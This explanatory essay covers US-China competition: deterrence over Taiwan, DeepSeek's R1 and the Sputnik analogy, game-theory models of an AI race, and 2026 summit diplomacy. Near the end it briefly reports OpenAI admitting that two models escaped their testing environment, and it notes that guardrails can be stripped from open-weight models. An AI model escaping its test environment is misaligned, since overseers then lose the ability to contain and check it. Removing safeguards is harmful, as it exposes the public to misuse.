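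Whether an American promise to defend Taiwan is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it would deter China. To take invented numbers, suppose that losing Taiwan would do America 10 units of harm and a war with China would do 100. Without a promise, America stays out and the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2. With a promise, any attack means war, so the promise is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an attack below 2 per cent, since 0.02 × 100 is also 2. If war would do only 30 units of harm, cutting the chance below about 6.7 per cent would be enough. Rachman mostly argues that losing Taiwan would do great harm, while Bandow mostly argues that a war would. Neither has good evidence for how far a promise would reduce the risk of an attack.

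War games do not settle the question, since they show heavy losses on both sides. To show how much China could lose in an invasion, Rachman cites an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, in which China lost 138 ships and 155 aircraft. Bandow links to the same study in describing American losses, typically two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* estimates that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could die on each side.

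A war over Taiwan would probably stop chip production whoever won, so protecting the chip supply is a good reason to prevent a war but a poor one for joining it. If China attacked, the case for American intervention would have to depend mainly on Rachman's other two arguments. He gave the balance of power more space in 2025, when he called keeping Taiwan out of China's hands a critical American interest. He also argued that Taiwan could put up serious resistance on its own, which supports Bandow's case for selling it weapons without promising to fight for it. Swaine (2025), writing for the Quincy Institute, another think-tank that favours military restraint, warns that calling Taiwan a "vital" interest would mean treating an attack on it as a threat to America's own survival.

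### Washington's position in 2026

Trump has not repeated Biden's pledge. Before his visit to Beijing in May 2026, some speculated that he might say the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence, instead of merely not supporting it. In *A weakened Trump arrives at Xi's court* (2026), Rachman wrote that this small change in wording would be a big win for Xi, because it would put more pressure on Taiwan to discuss unification. Some Chinese commentators had compared the trip to Margaret Thatcher's visit in 1984, when she agreed to hand over Hong Kong. Rachman rejected the comparison, since Taiwan is not an American colony and Trump cannot sign it away, but he thought Trump could seriously weaken the island by signalling less support.

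The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). By Beijing's own account, he kept to the older wording.

Arms sales are a more worrying sign. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Trump has held up a $14 billion package of missiles and air defences that Congress approved in January, and has called it a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing. He also said he had discussed arms sales with Xi, although Washington assured Taiwan in 1982 that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about them. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) warned that his remarks could erode trust among America's allies. Rachman feared that a Chinese takeover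 of Taiwan would cause the same loss of confidence.

The United States is still arming Taiwan, however. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that an earlier $11 billion package is going ahead and that Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16V fighters in October and November. A Taiwanese defence expert blames delays in missile deliveries on limited production, made worse by the war with Iran. Washington still officially won't say whether it would fight for Taiwan, and in polls over the past five years the Taiwanese have been about evenly split on whether it would send troops.

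## DeepSeek and the logic of an AI race

The export controls are based on the assumption that the country with the best chips will also have the best AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made that look doubtful. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for DeepSeek's research. On 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working before answering. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier.

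### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by trial and error. It gave the model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check, and the model wrote a batch of attempts at each one. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make attempts like the better ones in each batch more likely. It published the method and released R1's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. OpenAI did not release o1's weights or the details of its training.

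DeepSeek's R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on two mathematics tests and a programming test, and cost about a 27th as much to use, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 won each test by less than one percentage point. One of the mathematics tests has 30 questions, so R1's 0.6-point lead on it amounts to about a fifth of a question. The article judged R1 less capable than the American models, so its low cost was more surprising than its performance.

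Many headlines said DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. That figure was for V3, the general model from which it made R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. These numbers are low, but they aren't comparable with an American company's whole research budget.

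DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip whose links to other chips had been slowed to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by activating only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each word or word fragment, doing much of the arithmetic with short 8-bit numbers, and having the chips calculate while they waited for data from each other. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

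Investors took a week to react. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January, as Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) recounts. The company lost $589 billion in value that day, a record, according to Project Syndicate's *Why Does DeepSeek Matter?* (2025). Its share price had depended on the belief that AI companies would need ever more chips, and DeepSeek seemed to need far fewer.

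The investors who panicked overlooked that people tend to use more of something useful when it gets cheaper. If each answer needs a tenth of the chips, total demand for chips falls only if people ask for fewer than ten times as many answers. Nvidia's share price soon recovered, and by October 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion.

### The Sputnik comparison

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, using a rocket it had designed to carry nuclear warheads to America. The comparison implied that China, which Americans had thought was behind, had caught up or gone ahead, and that America should respond as it did in 1958, when Congress created NASA and paid for more science teaching. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for Silicon Valley (Stokel-Walker, 2025,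 *Will China's DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?*).

The British writer Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, replied that the comparison reveals more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. The history mostly supports him. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, while R1 roughly matched a model an American company had already built. DeepSeek also gave its model away, whereas the Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret. And Sputnik showed that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities, a far more direct threat than a cheap chatbot posed.

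The Engelsberg Ideas article offers Chinese precedents instead. China's nuclear physicists kept working after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and Alibaba outdid Yahoo in China with much less money and fewer staff. These precedents fit DeepSeek better because its engineers also had to work around a shortage.

The years after Sputnik offer one useful parallel. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, but it still went on to build up its missile forces.

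### Rachman's podcast on AI

The FT column "DeepSeek changes rules of AI's great game" was by John Foley, not Rachman. Rachman took up the contest that November in *The battle for AI supremacy*, an episode of his podcast, The Rachman Review. His guests were John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, and Caiwei Chen, who reports on China for the MIT Technology Review. According to the episode notes, they discussed the race between China and the United States to become "the 21st-century AI superpower".

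The notes contrast Silicon Valley's big companies, American research and American dominance in chips with China's cheaper and more efficient open models. They end with the question of whether China's approach will allow it to overtake the United States. They leave that question open and don't separate Rachman's opinions from his guests', so they show what he chose to discuss but not what he concluded.

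In 2026 Rachman devoted two episodes of The Rachman Review to the dangers of AI. In *The backlash against AI*, he and Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, discussed why people are worried and what governments can do to reduce the risks. Later that year he asked the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord whether AI could end humanity. The episode notes raise the possibility that it is already too late to regulate AI effectively.

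The notes for the Mallaby episode link to an FT column headlined "Pope's appeal can't change the AI race's risky logic", without naming its author. The link doesn't show that Rachman agrees with the column. Pope Leo XIV made the appeal in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the Catholic Church. According to the Washington Examiner's *The AI arms race*, he wants AI "freed from the logic of armed competition", and the letter cites the Red Cross and the abolition of slavery as achievements that once looked politically impossible. Whether his appeal can change that logic depends on what kind of race this is.

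### Arms races and space races

In an arms race, each side builds because it fears what the other will do with a lead, so neither dares to slow down alone. The table illustrates this with invented scores. Countries A and B each choose whether to race or to slow down and spend more time on safety. Higher scores are better, and A's score comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
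| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down. An appeal to conscience changes this outcome only if it changes the scores or makes promises enforceable.

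The United States and China can both lose from an AI race, so it is not a zero-sum game. If the two governments cared only about their lead over each other, it would be zero-sum, and neither would have any reason to negotiate. An agreement is worth having only because racing harms both countries.

The result also depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. Suppose a country that races alone might lose control of what it builds, so that its score falls from 4 to 2.5. Slowing down is then better if the other side also slows down, but racing is still better if the other side races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing gives it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. In this version inspections could be enough, since each government mainly needs to be confident that the other will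 slow down.

In a space race, each side tries to reach a visible goal first, and the prize is largely prestige and technological leadership. America landed men on the moon in 1969. The Soviet Union never did, and it suffered no great harm as a result. The loser of a space race can stop competing, or even cooperate with its rival. Kennedy proposed a joint moon expedition in 1963, and American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975.

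Rachman's November 2025 episode notes describe the rivalry in terms of supremacy and overtaking, which sounds more like a space race than an arms race. But his account of the failed climate talks in *Zero-Sum World* describes an arms-race trap. Applying that account to AI is an interpretation, though it fits well. Rachman asked Ord whether governments can still regulate AI effectively. That question is much harder to answer in an arms race, because any government that regulates alone may fall behind.

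DeepSeek gives its models away, which doesn't fit an arms race well, since countries don't usually publish their weapon designs. Giving a model away makes more sense as a bid for users, reputation and influence over technical standards. It can still hurt a rival, because American companies find it harder to charge high prices when a free model is nearly as good.

### Is there really a race?

A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, dislikes the metaphor of an AI race because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, makes a similar complaint in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the AI Race", and Kahl thinks it treats AI as having one finish line and one victor, as America did with the space race and the nuclear build-up.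 The nuclear build-up is an odd example, since it had no finish line and ended with two countries able to destroy each other, but this supports his larger argument that neither America nor China can achieve real dominance.

In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kahl discussed the danger of China dominating the global "AI stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and the products that use them. China would gain that kind of dominance by selling to other countries over many years, rather than through any single breakthrough.

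People who think the AI race has a finish line usually place it at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sets out their argument before questioning it. They believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so America should build as fast as possible and deny China as much technology as possible. The advantage would last, they usually argue, because AGI could improve itself faster than a rival could catch up.

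In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei claims more than he shows about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks how large the lead would have to be, and in which abilities. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Finally, he asks why we should assume that America would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all those things irrelevant. This last question does the most damage to Amodei's argument, because it suggests that AI might be dangerous even to the country that wins the race.

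The two countries also seem to want different things. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) contrasts American innovation driven by private investment with Chinese innovation driven by state planning, though DeepSeek, which a hedge fund financed, is an exception. The contrast is clearer in Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, including over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, but set no date for AGI.

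If Beijing mainly wants AI adoption, America could take more care over its most powerful models without giving China a decisive lead, and the trap described in the table may not exist. But Washington can't safely infer China's intentions from a published plan. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also openly say they are trying to build AGI.

Some critics think AI companies have exaggerated the race because they profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, addressed to the president, with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had an obvious interest, since his company sold data for training AI and had military customers. That is a good reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them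 wrong. The advertisement also appeared before the market panic over DeepSeek, so the panic can't have created the race story, though it made the story easier to believe.

The companies draw different conclusions from the race. Amodei has used the contest with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants looser ones.

Those who see AI as a race can reply that leaders act on that view whether or not it is accurate. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." If he believes this, Beijing has to plan for an America that is racing. That is enough to make China build faster, which then confirms the American belief. This is a convincing prediction about governments, and the missile gap is a good precedent. But it doesn't follow that racing is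 wise, and if the cycle depends partly on a false belief, leaders could weaken it by correcting that belief.

Mallaby, Rachman's guest, has questioned whether a Chinese gain must be an American loss. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma* he suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, since atom bombs were only ever dropped when America had a monopoly on them. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to survive an attack and knowing whom to hit back. An attack carried out with AI may be hard to trace, and many groups besides governments can use an open-weight model.

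### The gap and the talks in 2026

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and in the nearly two years since, China has neither overtaken America nor fallen far behind. A lag of a few months matters more than it used to, because models now improve more in that time.

The gap in computing power is probably more important, a point made in the title of another Mallaby podcast, CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. A rival can often work out how to match a published model, but it needs chips to run millions of copies and to test new ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent. In 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban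 on advanced chips, not money.

But China doesn't need the best model to gain influence. Stokel-Walker thought DeepSeek might make AI affordable for public services, although governments would have to weigh the political drawbacks of relying on it. That is a real choice for countries that, as Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Their choice matters more if Rachman is right that other countries' responses will decide who "wins".

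Washington and Beijing have agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was easy to accept because neither side gave up anything it wanted. In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms-control agreement and described two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. The second race complicates any bargain, since a government that promises to slow down has to make its own companies slow down too.

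By that summer the risks were harder to ignore. Mallaby's podcast on computing power opened with OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that AI was near the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting in Washington. The two sides planned to discuss keeping powerful models safe and out of the hands of terrorists and criminals, but both also brought grievances about competition, including over semiconductors.

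The day before Trump and Xi were due to meet at the White House, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi responding to a request to slow down by saying that if Trump was worried his AI was spinning out of control, he should do something about it. Xi would have another reason to refuse, because America would keep its lead if both countries slowed down equally. To make an agreement attractive, Washington would probably have to offer something in return, and China's AI companies most obviously lack the chips that America withholds to stay ahead.

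Keeping AI away from terrorists looks easier because both governments would gain, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and users can remove its safeguards. The notes for Rachman's episode on the backlash link to an FT report headlined "AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes", so American models have this problem too. China would give up more to solve it, because its leading companies compete largely through open-weight models, while most of their American rivals keep their best models private. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, with Vladimir Putin also present, The Rachman Review listed technology first among the tensions between the two countries, ahead of trade and Taiwan.
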